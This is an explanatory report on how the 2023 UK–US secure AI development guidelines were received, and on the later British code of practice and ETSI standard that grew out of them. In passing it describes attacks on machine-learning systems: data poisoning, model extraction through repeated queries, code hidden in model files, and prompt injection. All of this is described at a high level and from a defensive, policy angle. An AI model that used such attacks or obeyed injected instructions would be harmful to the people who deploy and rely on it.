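# How the 2023 secure AI guidelines launched under Lindy Cameron were received and criticised

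## What do the 2023 guidelines ask for, and what was Lindy Cameron's part in them?

The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development are 20 pages of advice on protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published them on 26 and 27 November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries, including Britain and the United States, endorsed them. The guidelines are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Supporters praised the international agreement, while critics thought the text was too general and too easy to ignore to change what developers do.

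Lindy Cameron was chief executive of the NCSC when the guidelines came out. Earlier that year she had warned publicly that AI companies might repeat the mistakes of the early internet, and the guidelines reflect the same concern. But many agencies worked on them, and it is hard to say how much of the text came from her.

### An adviser without power to compel

Cameron came to cyber security late. Her official biography, *Lindy Cameron*, lists more than two decades of work in development, crisis management and national security, including running the British aid offices in Baghdad and Kabul. She led the NCSC from October 2020 to February 2024, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site that reported on her appointment as British high commissioner in Delhi. In 2026 she became Permanent Under-Secretary at the Foreign Office, its most senior official.

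The NCSC dates from 2016 and is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as the country's technical authority for cyber threats, which monitors incidents, issues warnings and gives technical support. It does not enforce the law. In telecoms, for instance, the *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre* says that Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks and enforces compliance with security law, while the NCSC supplies expertise and has "no formal role" in Ofcom's procedures. *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU setting out how they will work*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, states that the NCSC "is not a regulator". An NCSC document on AI could therefore only be advice. Creating a legal duty would have required Parliament, or a regulator using powers granted by Parliament.

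### Cameron's case for building security in

Cameron made her argument at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, on 14 June 2023 (NCSC, *Annual Review 2023*, 2023). She began with the 1990s, when she was a management consultant and everyone around her was excited about the internet (Cameron, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, 2023). Most people assumed that users would behave well online, and the builders of the network gave little thought to security. Criminals and hostile states now exploit the resulting weaknesses, some of which are as old as the internet itself.

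Cameron argued that nobody should count on adding security to AI later, since much of today's digital infrastructure still rests on flawed foundations. She thought the companies that build AI systems and profit from them should share the risk, so that individual users do not bear it alone. These companies should predict how someone might attack a system and plan the defence while they are still developing it. This principle is called "secure by design", meaning that the maker of a technology builds security in from the start instead of leaving it to users or later repair. She said the United States and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance took the same approach.

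This is an argument by analogy, and she offered no figures on how often retrofitting fails or what it costs. A month later, in the BBC's *AI must have better security, says top cyber official* (2023), she gave a more technical reason, saying that models are so large and complex that security would be much harder to add later if developers neglected the basic principles early on. She was also blunter than in June about who should be responsible, saying she wanted producers to be thinking about security and did not want consumers to have to worry.

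The way machine learning works gives her view some support. When ordinary software has a flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data and stores it across a vast number of numerical values, so there may be no faulty line to find. Adversarial machine learning refers to attacks that exploit weaknesses particular to such systems. The BBC described a test in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an image-recognition system misclassified it as a speed limit sign. Such an attack can work without touching the car's software because the system relies on visual patterns that may differ from the ones a human driver looks for.

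An attacker can also start earlier by slipping bad examples into the training data, known as data poisoning. Lorenzo Cavallaro, a computer scientist at University College London, told the BBC that poisoning is hard to spot and is found only afterwards, through forensic analysis. If so, a developer who leaves security until after training may have no simple fix. It might have to retrain the model on clean data, if it can tell which data are clean.

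It was less clear how much of this was happening outside laboratories in 2023. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in the same report that industry was only just starting to acknowledge real attacks. Cameron argued for prevention before there was much public record of damage.

### Seventeen measures in four stages

In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), NCSC and CISA turned the principle into 17 measures, which fill eight of the 20 pages. They grouped the measures by stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They use "AI" to mean machine learning of every kind, but not older systems that follow hand-written rules. CISA stressed in its announcement that the advice was for all AI systems, not only the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

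The guidelines place responsibility mainly on the "provider", the person or body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Often one company trains a model, another builds a product on it through an application programming interface (API), and a third buys the product. NCSC and CISA reasoned that those further down this chain usually cannot see enough to judge the risks, so the provider of each component should take responsibility for the security of the users below it. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell them and advise them how to use the component securely. Users keep part of the responsibility, much as in Cameron's speech, but the provider should state which part. This is difficult in practice for the many intended readers who reach a model through somebody else's API, because they can pass on only what their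 supplier discloses.

At the design stage, the provider works out who might attack the system and what would happen if they succeeded. If it imports a model from a third party, it treats the file as untrusted code, scans it and opens it in an isolated environment, because a model file can contain instructions that run on the provider's computers when someone loads it. If the AI component can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the provider limits what it can do.

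The guidelines on development mostly cover record-keeping and control over suppliers. The provider should document where its training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. It should track versions so that it can go back to a known good state after an attack. For critical systems, it should have an alternative ready in case a supplier's component fails to meet the provider's security criteria.

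The most technical measures in the guidelines come under deployment. As soon as training ends, the provider should compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and share it so that others can check that they have the genuine model. The provider should also put controls on the interface through which people query the model, because an attacker without the file may still be able to reconstruct the model or its training data from enough answers. Customers should get audit logs at no extra charge, which they need to investigate their own incidents.

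Under the guidelines, the provider of a running system monitors its behaviour and logs user inputs, within the limits of privacy law. Updates install automatically by default. The provider treats a major update like a new version and tests it again, because a change to the data, the model or even the prompts can change how the system behaves. The provider also lets outside researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them.

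Under the guidelines, the provider runs security tests before release, such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In the same sentence, NCSC and CISA note in brackets that tests for safety and fairness are out of scope. The guidelines cover whether somebody can break, steal or manipulate an AI system. They leave it to other documents to address whether a system that nobody has tampered with gives dangerous advice or treats one group of people worse than another.

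### Advice in the present tense

Nearly all the measures describe a provider that already follows them, as in "You apply appropriate access controls to your APIs, models and data." None of them uses "shall", the word that marks a requirement in technical standards. NCSC and CISA used it once, in the disclaimer, which says that the publishers "shall not be liable" for loss or damage from the use of the document.

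The guidelines set no deadline or penalty and arrange for no audit. They encourage providers to share what they learn from incidents but do not require them to report attacks to anyone. The agencies were open about this. CISA wrote of "suggestions and mitigations", and the NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (2023), of "suggested behaviours". In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (2023), a blog post published on the day of the British launch, NCSC policy official Claire W placed the guidelines alongside two other recent voluntary efforts, the G7 countries' code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and the commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government. The only commitment in her post is that the publishers, the NCSC and CISA, would review the guidelines regularly, and they wanted to hear how people had put them into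 practice.

The measures vary a good deal in precision. An outsider could check whether a company publishes a hash of its model file. It is much harder to see how anyone would check that a provider is "confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI", which is also in the guidelines. Words such as "appropriate", "where possible" and "if necessary" recur throughout, and each provider decides what they mean in its own case. One defence of this looseness is that the guidelines apply both to a small firm with one chatbot and to a laboratory whose models foreign intelligence services would like to steal. NCSC and CISA say that not every measure will suit every organisation. A single list of fixed requirements would probably have been too strict for the small firm or too weak for the laboratory.

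### Who stood behind the text

Twenty-three agencies and ministries from 18 countries signed the guidelines, including the NCSC and CISA. The United States had three signatories (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland had two each. All the G7 countries were represented, as were Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but China and India were not.

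The agencies that signed the 2023 guidelines did not necessarily help draft them. Janil Puthucheary, a Singaporean minister, said the following year that his country had been "invited to co-seal" a document developed by the NCSC and CISA (Puthucheary, in *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel*). But Claire W described the two agencies as working "in partnership with international agencies", so some of the other signatories may have done more than endorse a finished text.

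NCSC and CISA also thank 17 outside organisations for contributing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and research bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute and RAND. (The lawyer Alexandra Brodie counted 19 and included Amazon, which is missing from the copy on the FBI's website.) Several of these companies are providers as the guidelines define the term, so they helped to write advice that applies to them. Their involvement may have made the advice more workable, but they did not sign the guidelines and took on no commitment by helping.

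Cameron led the agency that led the work, and she made the public case for it. The document names no individual authors, but the NCSC's press release linked it to her by recalling her Chatham House warning about retrofitting and presenting the guidelines as an effort to deal with that problem. In June Cameron had said that when the pace of development is high, "security can often be a secondary consideration", and the guidelines' introduction uses the same phrase. That does not prove that she wrote either passage, since the same staff may well have written both.

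### Cameron on binding rules

At Chatham House, Cameron neither called for a law on AI security nor argued against one, so the guidelines' voluntary form should not be taken as a sign that she opposed legislation. She had been more forthcoming about other technologies. Computer Weekly's *Commercial cyber products must be used responsibly, says NCSC CEO* reported that she was to tell an audience in Tel Aviv in June 2022 that companies selling powerful hacking tools have a responsibility to see that their sale is controlled.

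Her speech in Singapore that October, on internet-connected devices, is the closest parallel to AI. Infosecurity Magazine (2022) reported that she praised a series of British measures: a 13-point code of practice for manufacturers in 2018, a technical standard in 2020, and a bill, then before Parliament, to make such requirements law. The bill would ban universal default passwords, for example. She asked governments and manufacturers around the world to "enforce these standards". The bill became law, and the British government has since described it, in *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*, as the first legislation anywhere to set minimum cyber security requirements for consumer devices.

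She had already backed one case in which a code came first and compulsion followed about four years later. In October 2023, a few weeks before the guidelines came out, she was in Singapore again as the speaker at a session on generative AI. Singapore International Cyber Week's *High–Level Panel* programme describes the theme as how to gain the benefits of the technology while defending against attackers who use it, and does not mention legislation. Computer Weekly's *NCSC CEO Lindy Cameron to step down in 2024* reported the NCSC's December announcement that she would leave early in the new year for a diplomatic post. Any decision on whether to make AI security requirements compulsory, as had happened with connected devices, would therefore fall to others.

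## How did industry, security researchers and commentators respond?

Most of the specialists journalists asked about the guidelines liked them, but several of them also complained that companies could ignore the advice or would find too little detail in it to act on.

### Praise for the number of signatures

Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, told Reuters it was important that so many countries had signed. She said in the interview, which Insurance Journal republished, that governments had affirmed for the first time that AI "should not just be about cool features", speed to market or lower costs, and had agreed that security comes first at the design stage. Her argument rests on the shared statement of priorities, so whether it is sound does not depend on penalties.

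In the NCSC's launch announcement, Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called the guidelines "an historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers. But only the agencies, not the developers, had agreed to anything. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) quoted Mayorkas's phrase and added, "I wouldn't go that far, but it is still a useful read."

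Easterly and Mayorkas were praising guidelines that their own government had helped publish, but some outsiders were nearly as positive. Nic Chavez of the database company DataStax, quoted in Techopedia's *World's First Cybersecurity & AI Guidelines*, thought that by consulting other countries, the NCSC had produced reasonable recommendations that companies could act on quickly. Jeff Schwartzentruber, a machine-learning scientist at the security firm eSentire, told Techopedia that the guidelines would widen international cooperation on the regulation and use of AI.

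In *Expert Comment*, Joseph Carson (2023), chief security scientist at the security company Delinea, praised the guidelines' definition of AI. He pointed out that the term is very broad and found the scope of the guidelines "clear and transparent". This has some practical value, since developers can at least tell whether the advice is meant for their systems.

Stuart Davey of the law firm Pinsent Masons commented on the division of responsibility, noting that users bear much of the risk from insecure AI, while developers are best placed to understand it. In Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security*, Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace called the guidelines a "welcome blueprint", though he wanted developers to go further and show users how an AI system reaches its answers. Lewis had spent four years at the NCSC before joining Darktrace.

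### Advice that companies can ignore

Chris Hughes was the most prominent critic of the guidelines' voluntary status. He was chief security adviser at Endor Labs, a software security company, and a fellow at CISA, so he had no obvious reason to be hard on the agency. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, he said the biggest challenge was getting anyone to follow advice that was "all still largely voluntary". He contrasted this with the EU, where the language was "must" rather than "should".

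Hughes gave his reasons in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*. He argued that security costs money and slows development, while companies earn revenue by releasing products quickly, and that under this pressure people tend not to do what nobody requires. He also guessed that "should" appeared 51 times in the document. It appears fewer than 20 times, but the miscount does not affect his argument.

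Others expected much the same. AppleInsider called the document "just a wish list" and not even a good foundation. Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"* was more positive about the contents but predicted that companies would follow them inconsistently, as they do all other security advice. Gareth Halfacree, a technology journalist writing for Hackster.io, noted at the time that no major AI company had yet said it would adopt the recommendations. It was still early, but many of those companies had helped with the text.

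One advantage of voluntary advice is that governments can produce it quickly. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure told Computer Weekly that guidelines need no legislation, but that the agencies had still gathered their signatories impressively fast. He counted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, although only government bodies signed. Hughes himself told Dark Reading that regulation can be bureaucratic and can shut out younger companies. He hoped that some suppliers would follow the guidelines to stand out from their competitors.

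In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the guidelines could gain some legal weight without any new law. Many US state and federal laws already require companies to use "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, but what those words mean for AI is largely unsettled. Regulators might use the guidelines to decide.

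The firm advised developers to measure their practices against the guidelines, binding or not, because a regulator could use them to argue that a company's security was not reasonable. A regulator has to show this to penalise the company, and the law provides no list of AI precautions to check. Suppose that an attacker sends thousands of queries to a company's chatbot and extracts personal data on which the company trained the model. The regulator could point out that the guidelines, in which the government's own cyber security agency sets out its advice, recommend controls on the interface through which people query a model. A company without such controls would need to explain why it was reasonable to leave them out. A company that could show it had followed the guidelines would be in a better position.

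This seems plausible, but the firm was predicting what regulators "may" do and cited no case in which one had done it. Enforcement of this kind also tends to come after a breach, too late for the people whose data was stolen. The guidelines' loose wording would also limit their use to regulators, since recommending "appropriate access controls" does little to clarify a law that requires "appropriate" security. The argument is strongest for the few precise measures, such as publishing a hash of each model file.

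### Hopes and fears of regulation

Some people expected the guidelines to lead to binding rules but disagreed about whether that would be good. Carson hoped more governments would endorse the text and that this "might eventually lead to some form of regulation", so that somebody would hold developers to account.

Jason Turner, chief executive of Entanglement, shared the worry. He told Techopedia that guidelines written out of fear sometimes overreach, which could hold back innovation and make Britain less competitive. Schwartzentruber agreed that over-regulation could stall commercial AI but considered the risk small compared with the benefits of shared research. Chavez rejected the worry altogether because he thought security was becoming a selling point and Britain could attract business by being good at it.

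Turner's objection was conditional, and he did not name a measure in the guidelines that overreached. It would be hard to find one that did so on its own, since companies can skip any measure they consider excessive. His objection makes more sense as a concern about what governments might do next.

### Too general to act on

Several commentators found the guidelines vague or short on technical detail. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, loved the focus on AI security but told TechFinitive that the guidance was "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". Gharib Gharibi, head of AI and privacy at the data company TripleBlind, told Techopedia that without deeper technical detail, organisations and countries might interpret the guidelines differently. CyberScoop's *US and UK release guidelines for secure AI development* described the guidelines as "thin on technical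 detail", and SiliconANGLE called them "the barest of outlines" for technology managers.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, took nearly the opposite view of the document. In NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023), he welcomed it partly because it "defines specific actions" that reduce risk.

The advice on external libraries shows how both could be right. An external library is ready-made code that developers import instead of writing their own. NCSC and CISA tell providers to complete a "due diligence evaluation" of any such library, for example by checking whether loading an untrusted model could let an attacker run code on the provider's computers. A note points to a public demonstration of this attack using TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The demonstration hides malicious code in a "Lambda layer", a part of a model that can contain ordinary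 program instructions. An engineer who follows the note learns about a real danger and can study how it works.

But the passage does not explain how to evaluate a library, what test it has to pass or how often to repeat the check as the library changes. One company might spend an afternoon reading the library's documentation while another pays specialists to audit the source code, and both could say they had followed the guidelines. This illustrates Gharibi's worry. The example is also poorly worded, and can be read as asking for controls that would stop a system from loading an untrusted model safely, which cannot be what the agencies meant.

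NCSC and CISA want providers to hold suppliers to the security standards they set for themselves. Another difficulty with this arises when the library is open source, meaning that volunteers or companies publish the code for anyone to use. Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* objected that people who maintain free software are not suppliers and have no duty to meet a user's demands. Hughes said in CPO Magazine's *US, UK Lead 18 Nations in Adoption of AI Security Guidelines* that the guidance could have gone further on listing, scanning and governing open-source components.

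Thacker's more detailed complaints, also in CPO Magazine, hold up fairly well against the text:

- He said that it mentioned prompt injection only once. This is correct. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads, so that the model obeys the attacker, and NCSC and CISA name it in passing as an example.
- He said that it did not mention misconfigurations, which are insecure settings. The word is indeed missing, but the agencies do deal with the problem when they ask providers to make the most secure setting the default, or ideally the only option.
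- He wanted more on the risks of connecting language models to tools and plugins. The nearest advice is to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, which covers the main idea in one bullet point without discussing how such attacks work.

The best defence of the document is that NCSC and CISA intended developers to read other material too. They list some 20 further publications, including the NCSC's own principles for machine-learning security and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. They also name six open-source tools for testing models. Hughes gave the agencies credit for this. The references help a reader who has time to follow them, but a small firm still has to work out which ones apply to its product.

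### Little use to firms with decent security

One of the sharper remarks was that the guidelines would help organisations that did not know where to start but were not "very helpful for enterprises and other organisations that already have decent security". TechFinitive attributed this to Hughes, but CPO Magazine printed it as part of a longer statement by Thacker, directly after the sentence about vagueness that both outlets attribute to him. Thacker is therefore the more likely source. The remark also fits poorly with Hughes's description of the document, in the same article, as "sound and concise".

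That criticism was fair for much of the content, because a competent security team already controls access, keeps backups and plans for incidents. AppleInsider argued similarly that developers who were keenly aware of the need for security would probably ignore the advice.

However, a company can have decent ordinary security and still know little about attacks on machine learning. Anley wrote in NCC Group's statement that the guidelines gave useful examples of problems his firm was "finding in the wild", including data poisoning and leaks of sensitive training data. This suggests that at least some organisations had not dealt with these problems, although Anley did not say how many or how good their security otherwise was. SiliconANGLE complained about the document's brevity but said a company could use it to build a security playbook and to train people new to AI development.

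### China's absence

Gharibi told Techopedia that the absence of major players such as China might make the guidelines less effective and less widely applicable. SiliconANGLE also found China's absence notable, especially because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration earlier the same month. In that declaration, Britain, the United States, China and 25 other countries stressed the need to address the risks of AI. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, linked the two agreements in the NCSC's announcement, saying that Britain was "once again uniting nations and companies", although fewer countries endorsed the guidelines than had signed the declaration.

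The announcement does not mention China, which was probably missing because the two documents had different kinds of signatories. Governments signed the declaration, a general political statement. The guidelines are technical advice from cyber security and intelligence agencies, including the US National Security Agency and South Korea's intelligence service. Several of these agencies regard Chinese state hackers as a leading threat, so it would have been surprising if they had published the advice jointly with a Chinese agency.

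It is unclear how much practical difference a Chinese signature would have made, since it would have bound nobody and Chinese developers can read the published text like anyone else. Resilient Cyber suggested that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, including China, could use the guidelines to help put the declaration into effect. But Cameron had presented the guidelines as a step towards a "truly global, common understanding" of the risks, which is hard to claim without China, one of the main countries developing AI.

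Brucciani also noted the absence of the EU, which did not sign as a body. This matters less than it sounds, since agencies from six member states signed, including those of France, Germany and Italy.

### Bias, misinformation and a misreading

Martin Rand, chief executive of Pactum AI, told Techopedia that future versions of the guidelines could do more about misinformation, bias in AI models and AI's effects on democracy. A Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal noted that the guidelines avoided questions about the appropriate uses of AI and how developers gather their data. CPO Magazine listed intellectual property as another omission.

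These are real omissions, but NCSC and CISA had set out to write about security. Cyber security agencies have no special expertise in democratic debate or copyright, and a document that tried to cover everything would probably have been even vaguer. Security does overlap with other concerns, though. Journal of Cyber Policy gave the example of sentencing algorithms used by courts, which critics already accuse of racial bias and which could become more biased if somebody deliberately fed them false data. Measures against data poisoning would help prevent that, but they would not address bias already present in genuine records.

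Kevin Surace, chair of the security company Token, wrongly credited the guidelines in comments to SiliconANGLE with going "further to address bias in models" and including methods for consumers to identify AI-generated material. NCSC and CISA mention fairness only in passing, and they advise handling AI-generated content according to its sensitivity, which concerns confidentiality, not labelling. Surace may have been thinking of President Biden's executive order of the previous month, which CyberScoop described as calling for standards on watermarking AI-generated content.

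### Assessments since 2023

Nearly all of these people worked for technology or security vendors, and most spoke within days of publication. They knew the field, but nobody had yet had time to try the guidelines on a real project. Some also had a commercial interest in their advice. Troy Batterberry, chief executive of EchoMark, told Journal of Cyber Policy that monitoring would not stop employees from leaking information and recommended watermarking, which his company sells.

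Later assessments of the guidelines themselves are hard to find, and researchers have mostly looked at AI guidance as a whole. *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (2024) searched academic papers and grey literature, such as reports and websites, for security guidelines on how the components of AI systems should fit together. It found none in the grey literature it examined. This question is narrower than the one NCSC and CISA addressed, but it concerns the kind of detail Thacker had wanted.

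The closest thing to a later assessment comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had contributed to the 2023 guidelines. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) built on an earlier analysis of 52 guidance documents containing 7,741 recommendations and identified five problems with the existing guidance. There is too much of it, the sources overlap and sometimes conflict, and the language is often hard to follow. Many documents also set high-level goals without explaining how to reach them, or give the same advice for very different uses.

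Their criticism of missing detail closely resembles what Thacker and Gharibi said in 2023, though it applies to the whole body of guidance rather than the NCSC's text in particular. Crichton and colleagues responded by collecting more than 1,200 resources and linking them to steps an organisation can take, along with the stage of the work and the team likely to be involved. They also pointed out that AI changes so fast that detailed recommendations have to keep changing, while many broad principles of software security continue to apply. Staying general may have helped the NCSC and CISA guidelines remain relevant for longer, but it left more of the work to the reader.

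After a spate of cyber-attacks in 2025, a House of Commons committee recommended that the government make its voluntary Software Security Code of Practice compulsory. The Record reported that the committee wanted enforcement agencies to be able to penalise companies that fell short, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting Cyber-Threats Prompt Calls For Economic Security Bill* reported that it also wanted them to monitor compliance. The code covers ordinary software and is separate from the AI guidelines, but the committee was asking for the compulsion that Hughes had found missing from the guidelines.

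## Did the later British code and standard answer the complaint of vagueness?

The later code and standard answered the complaint in part. The UK government turned the guidelines into a code of practice that separates requirements from recommendations and assigns each to a particular kind of organisation. It also commissioned a long guide with examples for engineers. ETSI, a European standards body, then adopted almost the same text as a standard. But many of the requirements are still as general as the advice Thacker and Gharibi complained about, and a few measures became looser in the process. The code, the guide and the standard are all voluntary.

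### From guidelines to standard in two years

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code on 15 May 2024, six months after the guidelines. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says DSIT based the draft on the NCSC's text. DSIT also used a literature review by Mindgard, an AI security company, which had found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. DSIT thought a code was the right next step because it would set out specific actions for organisations across the supply chain.

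DSIT published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It has 13 principles, one more than the draft, because DSIT added one on the secure disposal of models and data. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 include at least one "shall" and so set a requirement. The other 23 are only recommendations.

DSIT also split the guidelines' "provider" into three roles. Developers create or adapt AI systems, system operators deploy them in their own organisation or for a client, and data custodians control the data. One company can play all three roles. The split helps with one kind of vagueness, since a company that only installs someone else's chatbot can now see which provisions are meant for it.

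From the start, DSIT planned to take the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* first appeared in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that it had 72 "trackable" principles, the same number as the code's provisions. In December ETSI published a new version as a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. National standards organisations had voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

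The new status created obligations only for standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Developers can still ignore the standard without penalty. Estonia's version of the ETSI standard has been valid since 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation alongside it.

### One measure, followed through four texts

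The wording changed, for example, in the advice on external libraries. In 2023, NCSC and CISA wrote, "if using an external library, you complete a due diligence evaluation", and their only example of what to check was the loading of untrusted models.

In the draft code, DSIT changed "you complete" to "they shall complete" and kept the example as something the assessment "could consider". Some consultation respondents suggested broader wording, so DSIT merged this provision with a neighbouring one on external APIs. Under provision 2.4 of the final code, developers and operators who use any external component "shall conduct an AI security risk assessment and due diligence process". The process must cover AI-specific risks and be in line with the company's existing software development processes. ETSI kept the sentence word for word and renumbered it 5.1.2-4.

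The final provision is firmer than the guidelines, because a company that carries out no assessment cannot honestly claim to follow the code. It also covers more, including models and datasets that a company gets from others. But DSIT left out the example of the untrusted model and did not specify what the assessment has to establish or when to repeat it. A company with careless development processes could run a careless assessment in line with them. Companies could therefore still interpret the requirement in different ways, as Gharibi had feared.

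Provision 7.2 is stricter. A system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with users. An auditor could ask to see that paperwork. However, the operator itself decides whether a component is poorly documented or secured.

### Where the detail went

Most of the practical detail is in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. The guide applies the provisions to four invented cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a company selling access to its own large model, and a small organisation developing an open one.

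He recommends taking external components only from approved sources and recording each one's origin, version, licence and history. Checksums can confirm that nobody has altered a file. The fraud detection team should also scan the model it imports for "serialization attacks", which are essentially the danger in the guidelines' library example. The team keeps approved models in an internal store, uses only those in the live system, and sets up alerts for security notices.

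This is much closer to what Thacker had wanted in 2023. It also deals with the difficulty of writing one text for both small firms and large laboratories. Sotiropoulos suggests that the company with the chatbot adopt a formal risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, while the small organisation can describe its risk assessments on a wiki page.

But Sotiropoulos notes that organisations can meet the provisions in ways other than his examples, so a company could skip every measure he lists and still claim to comply. He also left out how to verify compliance, saying that standards bodies have their own process for that and the certification industry has a part to play. ETSI assigned the task to a separate document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a report by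 the technology trade association techUK. So when ETSI announced the standard, auditors had a list of requirements but no finished ETSI method for testing whether a company met them.

### What an outsider can check

Some provisions did become easier to check. The draft listed model hashes among the things developers "should" document, while under the final code developers "shall" release hashes for any model components they make available to others. They must also publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, which anyone can look for on the company's website. If they train on public data, they must record where it came from, and the code recommends noting the web address and date. Those records would help a developer check whether a poisoned web page had ended up in its training data.

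Other changes went the opposite way:

- The draft required organisations to review their security awareness material at least every six months. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that officials removed all such time limits to avoid being too prescriptive. The final wording is "regularly", which Sotiropoulos interprets as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.
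- The draft recommended red teaming or similar tests. Some respondents found the testing provisions too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The final code requires security testing before release but does not mention red teaming, and it only recommends using independent testers.
- Under the guidelines, a provider's threat assessment includes threats specific to AI. Under provision 3.1 of the code, developers and operators "shall" analyse threats, but their threat modelling only "should" address attacks such as data poisoning. Other provisions partly make up for this, including one that requires a documented assessment of AI security risks before anyone decides to build a system.

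The final code omits two of the more concrete measures in the 2023 guidelines, free audit logs for customers and automatic updates by default. Both were fairly easy to check in a product. On logging and updates, the code requires only that operators keep logs and that developers supply security updates where possible.

DSIT had a reasonable motive for keeping the code general. AI changes quickly, and officials can revise examples in a guide more easily than requirements in a standard. ETSI describes its principles and provisions as "high-level", so it was not trying to write a detailed technical specification either. The code and standard are therefore clearest about whether a company has a process or document, and much less clear about how good that process or document has to be.

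### Did the consultation support the code as written?

DSIT received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. When asked whether the draft had enough detail to help improve security, 45% of the 107 respondents who answered said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT wrote that "a majority" found the detail sufficient, although 45% is less than half.

Even that 45% were not entirely satisfied. In their comments, they most often asked for more detail, including further provisions and guidance on how to put the code into practice. DSIT responded with the implementation guide but decided against expanding the code in this way. It cited the level of support for the existing detail, which is a weak reason given the figures, and its wish not to be prescriptive.

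DSIT got a much clearer result when it asked about its overall plan. Of 116 respondents, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. But the question described a package, in which a voluntary code would lead to a global standard with matching wording. DSIT did not ask respondents to choose between voluntary and mandatory rules. Someone who wanted a law could have answered yes because a voluntary code was better than nothing, or no because it was not enough. Some who disagreed called for mandatory rules immediately, while others thought a new standard was unnecessary.

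In a question closer to the issue, DSIT asked whether respondents agreed with its analysis of the alternatives, which included regulation. Of 98 respondents, 64% said yes and 20% said no. Those who disagreed often supported compulsory requirements. But the question covered seven alternatives at once, from legislation to an awareness campaign, so the result is not a clear measure of opinion on legislation.

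### A survey that cannot measure the guidelines' effect

DSIT also published a survey by IFF Research of 350 businesses that were using AI or considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. The survey cannot show that the guidelines had failed.

One problem is that DSIT published the results in May 2024 without giving the fieldwork dates in its summary, so it is unclear whether the businesses answered before or after the guidelines came out. Even if they all answered afterwards, they had less than six months to react, and there was no earlier survey to compare the results with. The survey also covered only seven sectors, and DSIT warned that the findings did not represent businesses in general. It asked businesses adopting AI, while NCSC and CISA had written the guidelines mainly for AI providers.

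The 47% may also make the situation look worse than it was. Among businesses that had no such practices or did not intend to have them, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. A firm that uses AI only to draft social media posts may not need separate security procedures. But another 14% had not considered such practices or did not know enough about them, which is more worrying.

When IFF Research asked whether businesses expected particular security features in the AI products they bought, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. This finding is less prominent but more relevant to the voluntary approach, because DSIT, like Chavez and Hughes in 2023, hoped that suppliers would compete on security. Suppliers have little reason to do so if most of their customers do not know what to ask for. DSIT said a code and standard would teach customers this, which is plausible but would take time.

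### The case for making the requirements compulsory

DSIT recorded that a minority of respondents wanted some requirements to become mandatory immediately, but it did not report their arguments in detail. Its own evidence supports their position fairly well. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures. According to the survey, customers were not demanding security. A careful company would therefore bear costs that a careless competitor could avoid, which is the problem Hughes had described.

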